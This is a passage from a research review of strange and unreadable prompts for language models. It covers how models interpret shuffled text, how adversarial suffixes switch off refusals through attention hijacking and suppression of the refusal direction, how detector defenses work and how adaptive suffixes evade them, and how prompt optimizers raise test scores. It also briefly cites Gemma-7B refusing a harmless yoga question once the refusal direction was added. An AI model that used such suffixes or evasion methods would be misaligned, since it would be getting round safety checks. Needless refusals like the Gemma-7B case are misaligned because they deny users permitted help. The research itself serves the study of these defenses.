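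| Invented facts, five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic, the two models used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Arithmetic, five other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The shuffled texts contained all of the original words, so the words alone can't account for the results. The search found arrangements and additions that made the jumbled text easier for models to use, including models not used in the search. The best result on the arithmetic stories, 75%, came from Llama-3-70B, which is larger than Mistral and Vicuna, the two models used in the search, so the effect is hard to explain as a quirk of those two.

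Duan and colleagues argue that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and put the rest back in order. To test for filtering, they deleted each token in turn and measured how much the model's final internal state changed. Deleting a token from the original text tended to change it more than deleting an added one.

Duan and colleagues have weaker evidence for the reordering. As a model processed the question, its internal state for the nonsense text became more similar to its state for the original. Some of that is expected, because both inputs end in the same question. They also converted a model's intermediate states into words and found fragments in a more natural order than in the input. The fragments are suggestive, but they are selected examples, and a model trained to predict the next word would produce some natural word pairs anyway.

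They also compared their strings with shortened texts that kept only the most influential tokens of the original. Even with 70% of the tokens kept, four models correctly answered only 12% to 25% of the arithmetic questions. This is weaker evidence against the keyword explanation than it appears, because in the printed example, the shortened story about Carly's starfish had lost the number 14, so no reader could have answered the question.

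### Training on nonsense instructions

Duan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from such text, in the only one of their experiments that changed the models' weights. They started with LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers that researchers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. GPT-4 shortened the instructions, and the search then turned them into nonsense. The answers stayed in plain English.

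They then compared each model with a copy trained on the readable instructions, and GPT-4o chose the better response. The win rate was 49.8% for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B, where 50% means equally good. Models trained on random tokens or empty instructions did much worse.

On MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers, nonsense instructions had a smaller advantage over empty ones for the two smaller models than for Llama-3-70B. Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% with either readable or nonsense instructions and 58.2% with empty ones, while Llama-3-70B scored 74.8% with nonsense instructions and 63.1% with empty ones. Much of what the smaller models learned probably came from the answers, so the near-equal win rates don't mean that a nonsense instruction carries everything the original did.

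Training on nonsense versions of school mathematics problems also helped four models solve new nonsense problems. They got 31.8% right, compared with 20.6% after training on readable versions. They may have learned some patterns in how the search damages text.

### An accident or a damaged language?

The experiments suggest that strings which began as English or imitate an English prompt are damaged language. These strings work on other models, keep related words, and respond to some changes in ways that fit their meaning. Duan and colleagues' limitations section supports this reading more than their title does, because the results became much worse when they barred the original words from the search. Their models were therefore interpreting broken English with additions, and the experiments give little support to a separate language that only models understand.

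The case is weaker for strings that start from arbitrary tokens and aim at one exact sentence. Cherepanova and Zou started theirs from a row of exclamation marks, and deleting all the punctuation broke 97% of the working strings for LLaMA2. A model can usually still process an English sentence without punctuation, so these strings seem to depend on details that have no counterpart in ordinary reading. A single string could easily combine a few keywords used in their ordinary sense with other tokens that work only on one model.

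Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, put the blame on the search, because it ignores how probable the prompt is as a piece of text. They use Bayes' rule to bring that in:

p(prompt | answer) ∝ p(answer | prompt) × p(prompt).

The last factor acts as a fluency penalty, but the search is different. It starts with a question written by a model trained to generate questions from answers. It then proposes small edits and accepts or rejects each at random, with odds that depend on the product of the two factors.

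They tested this on 371 questions with a version of Llama-3.2-1B. A language model judged which method gave the most plausible pair of question and answer, and it chose theirs 329 times. Their questions made the answers slightly less probable than the original human questions did, while ordinary greedy search made them more probable. The readable questions didn't always make sense. For a question about the two sides in the First World War, the method returned "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and the model answered "France".

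A better search still doesn't explain why models respond to the nonsense so precisely, which is what the other studies disagree about.

### What a reader can recover

Keywords often reveal a prompt's topic, and sometimes most of the instruction. In "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", "két" is Hungarian for "two", and a reader who knows this can work out nearly all of the instruction, which is to name two ways to aerate soil. Another string, which imitates a request for an opinion on problems that could arise from using AI, contains "problem", "caused", "To use", "AI" and "vil", which means "will" in Danish.

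People can also tell roughly which tokens matter once they know the output. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, the four researchers labeled each token as important or not while looking at both the string and its continuation. Tokens they called important had a median of 2 harmless substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. All four agreed on 63% of a small sample. But they were experts explaining a known output, which is much easier than predicting one.

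Failed strings show how hard it is to predict a prompt's effect from its text. Cherepanova and Zou searched for a prompt that would make Vicuna-7B write that Eric was now officially burdened with an oppressive mortgage. The search returned a string containing "officially", "Eric", "now" and "mortorage", from which a reader could make a fair guess at the subject, but the model wrote about cleaning services.

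A reader can't yet tell such a string from one that works, and the dissections don't provide a rule for doing so. It is also unclear why a filler token can't be deleted when hundreds of unrelated tokens can replace it, or why order matters so much in strings without grammar. Researchers can answer these questions for a particular string by deleting and swapping its tokens, but they have to run the model to do it, and the results apply only to the output they measured.

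## Nonsense suffixes that switch off refusals

Adding an adversarial suffix to a harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, can make a chat model comply when it would normally refuse. Most of these suffixes come from gradient search. Researchers understand them better than other unreadable prompts because their effect is known and several groups have traced it inside the model.

### How often the suffixes work

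In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 harmful requests. The suffix they found for Vicuna-7B worked on 100% of them, and the one for Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 88%. On 100 requests not used in the search, the rates were 98% and 84%, so the suffixes didn't depend on the content of particular requests.

Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial models of the time. At least one of several suffixes succeeded for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to PaLM-2, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. The best single short suffix reached 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4, which complied with 8.0% of the requests without a suffix. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked better on the GPT models because Vicuna, one of the models used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

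Later tests found much less transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same combinations of models and tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They used a separate model to judge whether answers were harmful, while the earlier work relied partly on matching phrases. The suffixes worked on some models, but on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B they made no difference on average. Suffixes found on Llama2-7B-Chat did not work reliably on the 13-billion-parameter version. Even suffixes found on that larger model raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

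The resistant models were trained on people's preferences between answers, while the more vulnerable ones were mostly trained to imitate example answers, including refusals. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that this search doesn't reliably find widely transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes can't exist.

Success on the original model also varies. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, searching for a separate suffix for each request succeeded 79.5% of the time on Qwen-7B but 34.5% on Llama-2-7B with its usual system prompt, according to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024).

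The basic attack almost never works on some newer open models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) used the same search budget for each model and found success rates of 41.0% on Mistral-7B, 6.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes the difference to heavier safety training. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports that the attack was ineffective on both models it covers.

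These recent tests use small open models, so they provide little evidence about the commercial systems of 2025 and 2026. Testing a commercial system from outside would not settle how its model responds either. As Meade and colleagues point out, the company may have blocked known suffixes, and outsiders can't tell which filters run before and after the model.

### Crowding out the request

A chat program wraps the user's message in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the message and the answer. The model's internal state at those positions largely determines how the answer begins. The model builds that state by using attention to draw information from earlier positions. Each attention unit, called a head, has weights that add up to one, so more weight on one part of the prompt leaves less for the rest.

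Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that suffixes work mainly through these few positions. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small chat model, and combined them with 741 harmful requests. In 1,000 of the successful attacks, they blocked attention to the suffix from one group of later positions at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked it from the template positions, but few failed when they blocked it from other positions.

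The search favors suffixes that make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request, so a suffix might only supply that opening. To check, Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote an agreeable opening for the model themselves and repeated the test. For most suffixes, blocking the same link still stopped more than 60% of the attacks, so the suffix affects more than the first words of the answer.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, using 300 pairs of attacks that made the same request, one successful and one failed. During the failed attack, they replaced the attention outputs at the template positions with those from the successful one, leaving the prompt unchanged. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, so the attention outputs at those few positions are usually enough to produce the effect.

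To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last template position into contributions from the earlier tokens. The score for a group of tokens, such as the suffix, is

dominance = (group's contribution · total output) / |total output|²,

where the dot is the dot product, a measure of how far two lists of numbers point the same way. The scores for all parts of the prompt add up to one. If the suffix scored 0.8 in some layer, it would supply 80% of the attention output there, and the request and the template would share the rest.

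In one example, the request's contribution began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this pattern hijacking. A row of exclamation marks in the same place did not produce it. Across 30 requests, the optimized suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including random words, a fact about wombats, formatting instructions and hand-written commands to comply.

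Hijacking was stronger in suffixes that worked on many requests. Among 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between hijacking strength and how widely a suffix worked was 0.55 in the layer where it was highest, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 0.62. These correlations are moderate, so hijacking doesn't fully explain why some suffixes work more widely than others. But the relation also held when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attacks the model refused, so it isn't just a side effect of the model complying.

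### Weakening the strongest links

If hijacking causes the compliance, weakening it should bring the refusals back. Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced the strongest 1% of attention links between the user's message and the template positions to a tenth of their strength. The method needs no training and no knowledge of where a suffix begins, so they could apply it to every prompt, including harmless ones.

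| Model | Attack success, before → after | Preferred answers to ordinary requests | Correct answers to exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The third column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answer to that of an older reference model. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose a mix of attacks in which 60% had already succeeded, so the starting rate is 60% for every model and doesn't measure how vulnerable each one is.

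Performance in ordinary use fell by about two percentage points at most. This is good evidence that the strongest links matter much more to the attack than to normal answers. The suffixes came from searches on unprotected models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it. About a quarter of the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B still worked, so some suffixes may use weaker links or other routes.

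### The refusal direction

Another line of research began with what a refusing model has in its internal state, regardless of suffixes. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded their states at the template positions. They then calculated

refusal direction = average state for harmful instructions − average state for harmless instructions.

The result is a list of numbers as long as the state, and it can be pictured as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues calculated a direction for each layer and template position and kept the one with the clearest effect on refusals.

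Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and changing this one direction controlled refusals in all of them. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. Removing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. The name "refusal direction" describes its effect, and Arditi and colleagues note that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

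They then used the refusal direction to examine one adversarial suffix on Qwen-1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last token position, the refusal direction was strong for the instructions alone and stayed strong with random suffixes, but with the adversarial suffix it dropped to about the level of harmless instructions.

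The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally drew on the harmful instruction, but with the adversarial suffix in place they drew on the suffix instead. This connects the two accounts, because the heads that would pass on the signal to refuse no longer get much information from the request, and the signal never builds up where the answer begins.

Arditi and colleagues studied only one suffix on one model. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied many suffixes, but they mainly measured how much each contributed, not which directions it affected. The combined explanation is plausible but has not been tested on a large scale.

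Attention hijacking also can't explain every case, because suffixes have some effect on models without attention. One such model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, carries information forward in a running state that it updates at each token. Bosco and Srinivasan used optimized suffixes to get it to comply with 22% of harmful requests, compared with 10.5% without suffixes in another of their tests. The suffix may crowd the request out of the running state, similar to what happens in attention hijacking.

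### Reading and strengthening the refusal signal

Bosco and Srinivasan's defense, published in September 2026, uses the refusal direction to protect the model. A detector reads the model's internal state once, after the prompt, and calculates

score = w · h + b,

where h is the state and the detector has learned w and b from harmful and harmless prompts. The score is the log-odds that the prompt is harmful. If the resulting probability exceeds a threshold, the program adds the refusal direction to the model's internal calculations in eight layers while it writes the answer. Otherwise it leaves the model alone.

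They tested this on Mistral-7B with 100 harmful requests, each with its own optimized suffix. The detector flagged all 100, and the share of successful attacks fell from 41.0% to 18.0% (95% confidence interval 11.7% to 26.7%). Refusals of harmless requests stayed at 11%, whereas strengthening the signal on every prompt raised them to 69%. When a second model judged the answers, attack success fell from 16.0% to 5.0%. The measured success rate therefore depends heavily on the judge, but the drop was large with both.

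Simply giving every flagged prompt a standard refusal would have done better, stopping all 100 attacks, because the detector flagged every one. Bosco and Srinivasan present the strengthening step as a test of whether the direction controls refusals, and say that it adds no protection beyond the detector. On Falcon-Mamba, the step worked for answers of 64 tokens, but at 256 tokens they found no setting that both stopped attacks and kept the text coherent.

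A detector can recognize a harmful request even when a suffix has stopped the model from refusing it, probably because the suffix comes after the request. These models process text from left to right, so a later token can't change the state at an earlier position. The suffix can keep information about the request from reaching the answer, but the states at the request's own positions still indicate that it is harmful. This may also explain a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues mention. *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper, found that suffixes barely change how a model represents harmfulness, while Arditi and colleagues found that suffixes strongly suppress the refusal direction. These findings can both be true if a model detects harm in one place and computes whether to refuse in another.

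The detector is still the weak point. When Bosco and Srinivasan optimized suffixes with the strengthening step on, the suffixes also lowered the detector's scores. Across 300 attacks on Mistral-7B, the attack success rate under the defense, as scored by the second judge, rose from 3.7% to 15.3%.

On Falcon-Mamba, suffixes aimed at the detector itself stopped it from firing on any of the harmful prompts. That detector averaged over all positions, so a suffix could pull the average down. Bosco and Srinivasan fixed this by giving more weight to the tokens that looked most harmful:

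pooled score = Σ (weight of token × score of token), with weights that rise steeply with the score.

The new detector then gives almost no weight to suffix tokens that look harmless. It again flagged every attacked prompt, even after 200 rounds of a search designed to evade it. Detectors can still raise false alarms, and an earlier version flagged 21% of a harder set of harmless requests that sounded suspicious.

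### Similar models and shared weaknesses

Internal measurements may also help predict transfer. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) compared models by whether they represent the same pairs of prompts as similar or different. Within a family of related models, suffixes transferred better between models with more similar representations (rank correlation 0.91). Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so similarity can't explain transfer in general.

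They used the idea for a defense that trains a small add-on to make a model represent harmful requests differently from how another, fixed model does. It also trains the add-on to move those representations toward refusal and keep ordinary answers intact. With suffixes from other models, the attack success rate fell from 36% to 1.1% on Mistral-7B and was at most 1.1% on all five protected models. The training used 30 harmful requests and no suffixes.

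Pushing the representations apart without the other goals stopped nearly all the attacks but also damaged ordinary answers. An older defense, Circuit Breakers, also did this, making 77% of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmless requests incoherent. *AnchorRep* was weaker against attackers with full access to the protected model. An attack that changed the embeddings directly, without using real tokens, still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models.

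### Telling an active suffix from an inert one

Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same search to find all their suffixes for Gemma2-2B. The suffixes look equally meaningless, but some worked on almost none of the 741 requests, while the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A perplexity filter can flag such text as unnatural, but a reviewer can't use it to identify which strings are dangerous. The dominance score gives some indication of this after one run of the model, before the model starts its answer.

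A high dominance score means that the suffix has unusual influence over the answer, while the harm detector identifies the harmful request without using information about what the suffix does. Both are useful because researchers already know which behavior is under attack and where in the model to look for it. If a nonsense string changed how a model rated a product, there would be no harmful request to detect, and the refusal direction would give researchers no reason to suspect the string.

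## Strange prompts that raise test scores

Strange prompts also turn up when nobody is attacking a model. Prompt optimizers are programs that try prompts on a task and keep the highest-scoring ones. Some of the best prompts they have found are broken phrases, half-deleted examples and stories about lighthouse keepers.

The optimizers differ mainly in how they propose new text. Some choose it token by token, some delete tokens from an existing prompt, and others have a language model write whole candidates. In each case, the score shows that a prompt works but not why. The prompt may only make the answer easier for the scoring program to find.

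### Choosing tokens by reward

In *RLPROMPT*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers. A small network chose a prompt's tokens one at a time. The researchers ran each finished prompt on the task model, computed a reward, and adjusted the network to make high-reward choices more likely. Unlike GCG, this method needs only the task model's outputs, not its gradients.

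For classification, the reward came from the margin by which the model preferred the right label:

gap = p(correct label) − highest p(any other label).

The gap is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. Deng and colleagues multiplied it by a larger number when the model was right, so that correcting an answer raised the reward more than making the model more confident in one. A simpler reward, the probability of the correct label, has a loophole because the search may find a prompt that makes one label very probable for every input.

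RLPrompt uses reinforcement learning to search for prompts. On RoBERTa-large, with 16 labeled examples per class, its five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy across seven classification tasks, compared with 68.6% for hand-written prompts and 56.7% for AutoPrompt, an older gradient-based search. The best prompts it found were ungrammatical. For example, on a separate task, rewriting reviews with the opposite sentiment, one was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

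Restricting the search to fluent text cut the perplexity of the rewriting prompts from about 254,000 to 82 and produced prompts like "I love my life (". The rewritten reviews kept less of the original content, scoring 52.4 for content preservation instead of 72.1. Hand-written prompts scored 64.2, so the restricted search, like gradient search with a fluency penalty, missed readable prompts that were better.

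The gibberish prompts transferred well to other models. RoBERTa-large scored 87.8% on film reviews with two-token prompts found on GPT-2-large, compared with 82.8% with a hand-written prompt. Prompts from small models generally worked on larger ones, while prompts from large models often did badly on smaller ones. Melamed and colleagues found the opposite pattern for strings that imitate English sentences, so model size alone doesn't predict which way prompts transfer.

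### Deleting tokens from worked examples

Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, started with readable prompts and only removed tokens, leaving the rest in order. In an early test, InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 81.5% on a set of arithmetic problems with a popular instruction to work a problem out step by step and be sure of the answer. It scored 86.7% when the instruction was cut down to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer".

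Most of their prompts consisted of worked examples, such as a film review followed by its label, with the new review at the end. Their program, PromptQuine, shortens such a prompt by a process modeled on evolution. The faster of its two versions works as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the original prompt.
2. Draw a fifth of the current prompts at random and pick the best of them as a parent.
3. Copy the parent and delete one to four random tokens from the copy.
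4. Score the copy on a few labeled examples, using the reward from RLPrompt.
5. After making 50 copies this way, keep the best 30 and discard all the older prompts, even the good ones.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the prompts average fewer than 15 tokens or the program reaches its limit, normally 10,000 prompts.

PromptQuine discards older prompts so that one early success doesn't take over the population. Greedy searches can also get stuck on a prompt that isn't the best available, and when Wang and colleagues had one delete tokens in different random orders, it ended at different prompts with different accuracies. Because scores from a few examples are unreliable, PromptQuine's last step is to test its top candidates on 200 held-out examples and pick the one that does best.

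| Prompt for Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average accuracy on six classification tasks |
|---|---|
| RLPrompt | 67.5% |
| One example per class | 69.6% |
| Four examples per class | 72.0% |
| Promptbreeder, in which a language model rewrites instructions | 75.8% |
| One example per class, pruned by PromptQuine | 77.5% |
| Four examples per class, pruned by PromptQuine | 81.3% |

PromptQuine removed about half the tokens from the one-example prompts. The benefit varied widely between tasks. Accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences rose from 66.7% to 86.5%, but accuracy at judging film reviews rose only from 95.9% to 96.2%. A simpler pruner also raised the model's score on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, from 68.0% to 77.1%.

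Wang and colleagues write that the pruned prompts always match or surpass those from the best existing optimizers, but their own results include exceptions. GPT-2 classified news items with 75.3% accuracy using RLPrompt's prompts and 66.7% using those from PromptQuine, a pruning method. On a commonsense test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 85.9% with RLPrompt and 75.1% with the simpler pruning method.

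Much of PromptQuine's improvement didn't require gibberish. One method compared with PromptQuine tries every possible deletion, makes the best one, and repeats. It stopped after removing only 8.7% of the tokens and still averaged 75.3%, achieving more than two-thirds of PromptQuine's gain over the original prompts.

The pruned prompts still seem to work as examples. Many kept label words such as "great" and "terrible", and removing those words lowered accuracy slightly on average. With random words as labels, models did little better than guessing on unpruned prompts, but some pruned prompts came close to the accuracy of prompts with sensible labels, especially on a 70-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues have no explanation for this.

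They also could not predict which tokens to delete. Trial and error worked better than ranking tokens by attention or by gradients, and better than existing programs for compressing prompts. One of those programs lowered the average in the table from 69.6% to 55.7%. Even after pruning, small changes to the template around the examples moved accuracy on one task between 60.8% and 75.1%.

An attacker can use the same loop by changing what the score measures. When Wang and colleagues gave higher scores to prompts that made the model comply with harmful requests, pruning raised the success rate of a two-example attack on Vicuna-7B from 54.7% to 97.5%.

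### Candidates written by a language model

A language model can also propose the prompts, which usually keeps them readable. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, OPRO. In each round, the optimizing model receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and three sample problems. It writes eight new instructions, and the program scores them on a small set of training problems and adds the best ones to the list for the next round. Unlike some later optimizers, OPRO doesn't depend on any explanation of why an instruction scored well.

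OPRO's best-known instruction is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step." and 34.0% with no instruction. The instruction also raised scores on two other sets of math problems that OPRO had not used.

A reader would expect all these instructions to help but would struggle to rank them. "Break this down." scored 79.9%, almost as much as the best instruction, while the longer step-by-step instruction that Wang and colleagues later pruned scored only 58.8%. On the same arithmetic problems, that longer instruction had scored about 3 percentage points higher than "Let's think step by step." with InstructGPT, but Yang and colleagues found that it scored 13 points lower with PaLM 2-L. Changing the model reversed the ranking of two instructions with nearly the same meaning.

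In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) began by testing encouragement. They combined openings such as "You are an expert mathematician." with closings such as "This will be fun!" to make 60 system prompts, including an empty one, and ran them on GSM8K with three open models. No rule held for all three. The encouraging prompts averaged 40% on 100 questions when Mistral-7B reasoned step by step, compared with 35% for the empty prompt. None of them beat the empty prompt when Llama2-70B answered without reasoning.

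They then had each model optimize its own prompts. They wrote that the resulting prompts looked so odd that someone who saw them before the scores might have expected them to fail. It is less clear how much better these prompts were than the encouraging ones. For Llama2-70B, the best encouraging prompt scored 70% on the 100 questions used to choose it and 39% on another 100, while the optimized prompt scored 60% and 61%. The 60 encouraging prompts averaged 66% on the first set, so picking the luckiest one can't explain a drop of 31 points. Something else about the second set must have hurt the encouraging prompt.

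### Prompts that avoid the task on purpose

The oddness of the prompts in these experiments was a side effect. In *Spurious Prompts* (May 2026), Batorski and colleagues deliberately searched for odd prompts, which had to be readable and improve a model's score without mentioning the task.

Qwen3.5-27B wrote the candidate prompts. For GSM8K, it was told to write system prompts that had nothing to do with mathematics but still had the assistant answer the user's question, preferably mysterious or ritualistic prompts. A word filter then rejected any candidate containing a forbidden term, such as "number", "fraction" or "calculate". Other tests had their own lists of forbidden terms. For example, a prompt for medical questions could not mention patients or diagnosis.

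The search began with 24 candidate prompts. The program scored them on training questions and gave the best five back to Qwen3.5-27B, which wrote 24 variations. After three such rounds, the program chose the winner using a separate set of validation questions. The search tried about 96 prompts in total, far fewer than the thousands that PromptQuine tries.

The winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B on GSM8K was the "Order of the Burnt Scroll", which casts the model as an archivist who feeds each inquiry into a fire until a single symbol survives. The model scored 92.0% with this kind of prompt, compared with 83.1% for both step-by-step prompting and PromptWizard, an optimizer that uses information about the task.

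The averages over seven tests, covering mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and murder mysteries, were less one-sided:

| Model | Spurious prompt for each test | One spurious prompt for all tests | PromptWizard | Step-by-step prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7% | 41.1% | 39.6% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 34.3% | 34.1% | 35.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.8% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 49.4% |
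| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2% | 73.3% | 68.0% | 59.8% |

Only the largest model did clearly better with spurious prompts than with both step-by-step prompting and PromptWizard. The comparison with step-by-step prompting also gives the spurious prompts an advantage, because a search chose them from dozens of candidates while the step-by-step wording was fixed. PromptWizard is the fairer comparison because it also searches for prompts.

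Several of the test sets are small. When a benchmark had no official training set, Batorski and colleagues kept 20% of its questions for testing, which left 100 problems for one of the two mathematics benchmarks. A score near 50% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about 10 points. The results on GSM8K are more reliable because its official test set has over 1,300 problems.

### How much comes from shorter answers?

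The models could write at most 256 tokens per answer, or about 200 English words. Every prompt required a last line beginning "Final answer:", and the scoring program looked for the answer there. If a model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, it never writes that line and gets no credit, even if its reasoning was correct up to that point. A prompt that makes the model write less would raise its score without making it better at the task.

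The spurious prompts contain many instructions to write less. The Burnt Scroll prompt includes "Keep your words minimal and heavy". Others tell the model not to describe the object in the story, discuss the rejected options or explain its choice. This was partly by design, since the instructions to Qwen3.5-27B recommended devices such as "one final utterance" and "no branching into alternatives".

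The single prompt that did best across all seven tests on Qwen3.5-27B has almost no story. It is a plain request for the answer alone and begins "Apply a strict output filter that removes all conversational elements, context, and justification". It averaged 73.3%, about the same as the 73.2% average for prompts tailored to each test. On the smaller mathematics test it scored 50.7%, while a tailored prompt about a scribe copying a forbidden text scored 46.0%. The margin of error is too large to rank the two, but there is no sign that the scribe story helped more than the plain request.

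The gains on Qwen3.5-27B also fit this explanation. On OpenBookQA, which has easier science questions that need little reasoning, the spurious prompts scored 95.7% and step-by-step prompting scored 95.8%. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, the spurious prompts scored 54.4% and step-by-step prompting scored 33.3%. Prompts that ask the model to write more did worst on GSM8K. Analogical prompting, in which the model first recalls similar problems, scored only 47.3% there, while OLMo-3-7B, a much smaller model, scored 89.7% with its spurious prompts.

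A request for a short answer may also explain why gibberish prompts did about as well as the stories on GPQA. Batorski and colleagues print one gibberish prompt that raised accuracy, and it surrounds its nonsense with "Pick the mark", "No extra text", "One char" and "Do not write more".

None of this proves that the length limit caused the improvement. Batorski and colleagues don't report how long the answers were or how many the limit cut off. The scribe prompt is also some evidence against this explanation. It tells the model to describe the scratch of the quill and the smell of fresh ink, which should make its answers longer, yet it beat every standard method on that test. The model may have ignored the request for description, but checking that would require seeing the outputs.

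Their controls address other explanations. In the steering tests, they added the same "Final answer:" requirement to the hand-written instructions, so the closing line alone can't explain those differences. They also showed that PromptWizard's prompts were nearly three times as long as the spurious ones, which rules out longer prompts as the cause, but not longer answers. Finally, they used embeddings to compare the prompts with descriptions of the tasks, and found that the spurious prompts were about as dissimilar to the tasks as random text. That test can detect a hidden mention of mathematics, but it would miss an instruction to answer briefly, which is no closer to mathematics than to medicine.

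Another experiment broke the murder-mystery prompts for Qwen3.5-0.8B into parts. Successful prompts shared seven parts, including a role, a duty, a tone of voice and a list of prohibitions. A prompt with only the required last line did little better than guessing. Adding the duty, the voice and the role helped, and the prohibitions brought the largest final gain. The useful parts were mostly instructions about how to choose and what to leave out. The test set seems to have only 50 questions, so the exact ranking of the parts is uncertain.

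An easy and decisive control would be to give the models a much higher output limit and add a plain baseline, such as "Answer briefly and end with the final answer", chosen from as many variations as the spurious prompts were. If the spurious prompts still scored higher, the effect of their stories would need an explanation.

### Weak transfer between tests

Format probably explains much of the failure to transfer as well. OLMo-3-7B scored 14.2% on GSM8K with prompts found for it on medical questions, compared with 89.7% with prompts found on GSM8K. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 0.1% with the medical prompts. The medical test is multiple-choice, and prompts for such tests normally end with a request for an option letter, which can't match GSM8K's numerical answers. OLMo-3-7B lost at most 5 points when prompts were transferred between the two mathematics tests, which both require a worked-out answer.

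Some prompts transferred between models better than the drop on Qwen3.5-0.8B suggests. On Llama-3.2-1B, the GSM8K prompts found for OLMo-3-7B scored 36.5%, close to the 38.7% of prompts found for Llama itself. On the medical questions, both small models lost only about 2 points with OLMo's prompts, but their scores had little room to fall, since nearly every prompt left them at around 40%.

### Steering toward particular answers

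Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that push a model toward a particular kind of answer and compared them with direct instructions such as "Always pick the first answer". The table shows how often each model gave that kind of answer.

| Desired answer | Qwen3.5-0.8B, direct → spurious | Qwen3.5-27B, direct → spurious |
|---|---|---|
| First option (GPQA) | 51.1% → 68.2% | 92.2% → 99.7% |
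| Any wrong option (OpenBookQA) | 63.4% → 63.9% | 92.0% → 81.0% |
| Even number (GSM8K) | 70.8% → 75.2% | 89.5% → 68.9% |
| Prime number (GSM8K) | 13.4% → 14.4% | 65.7% → 15.4% |
| Number below 10 (GSM8K) | 21.8% → 28.0% | 78.0% → 18.3% |

Spurious prompts steered models toward the first option more effectively than the direct instruction did in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. The results for steering toward wrong answers were mixed, but some effects were large. Qwen3.5-27B normally gets about 96% of the OpenBookQA questions right, but with a spurious prompt it chose a wrong option 81% of the time.

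The evidence that spurious prompts can steer which numbers a model gives is weak. Batorski and colleagues write that direct instructions are usually weaker than spurious prompts for this task, but each kind did better in six of the 12 comparisons, and direct instructions did better by up to 60 points on the largest model. They also don't report how often the models give even, prime or small numbers without steering. With the spurious prompts, the share of primes was between 14.4% and 15.4% on all four models, as expected if the prompts had no effect and about 15% of the correct answers were prime.

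The steering prompts also seem related to their goals. The instructions asking Qwen3.5-27B for first-option prompts included suggested phrases such as "seize the foremost truth" and "the initial path is the only path". One resulting prompt describes a cave where only the first breath is visible, adds that "the first one is the only presence felt" when options appear, and asks for "the letter of the first breath". The printed prompt for wrong answers includes "Select the option that feels like a mistake in the weave". Both are disguised instructions, and a careful reader could guess their effects.

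Nonsense prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose the first option on 57% of the GPQA questions, compared with 99.7% for the stories about first breaths and similar themes. Batorski and colleagues conclude that steering toward one specific output requires a coherent story. That story has to convey the idea of being first, so the model is probably following the story's meaning.

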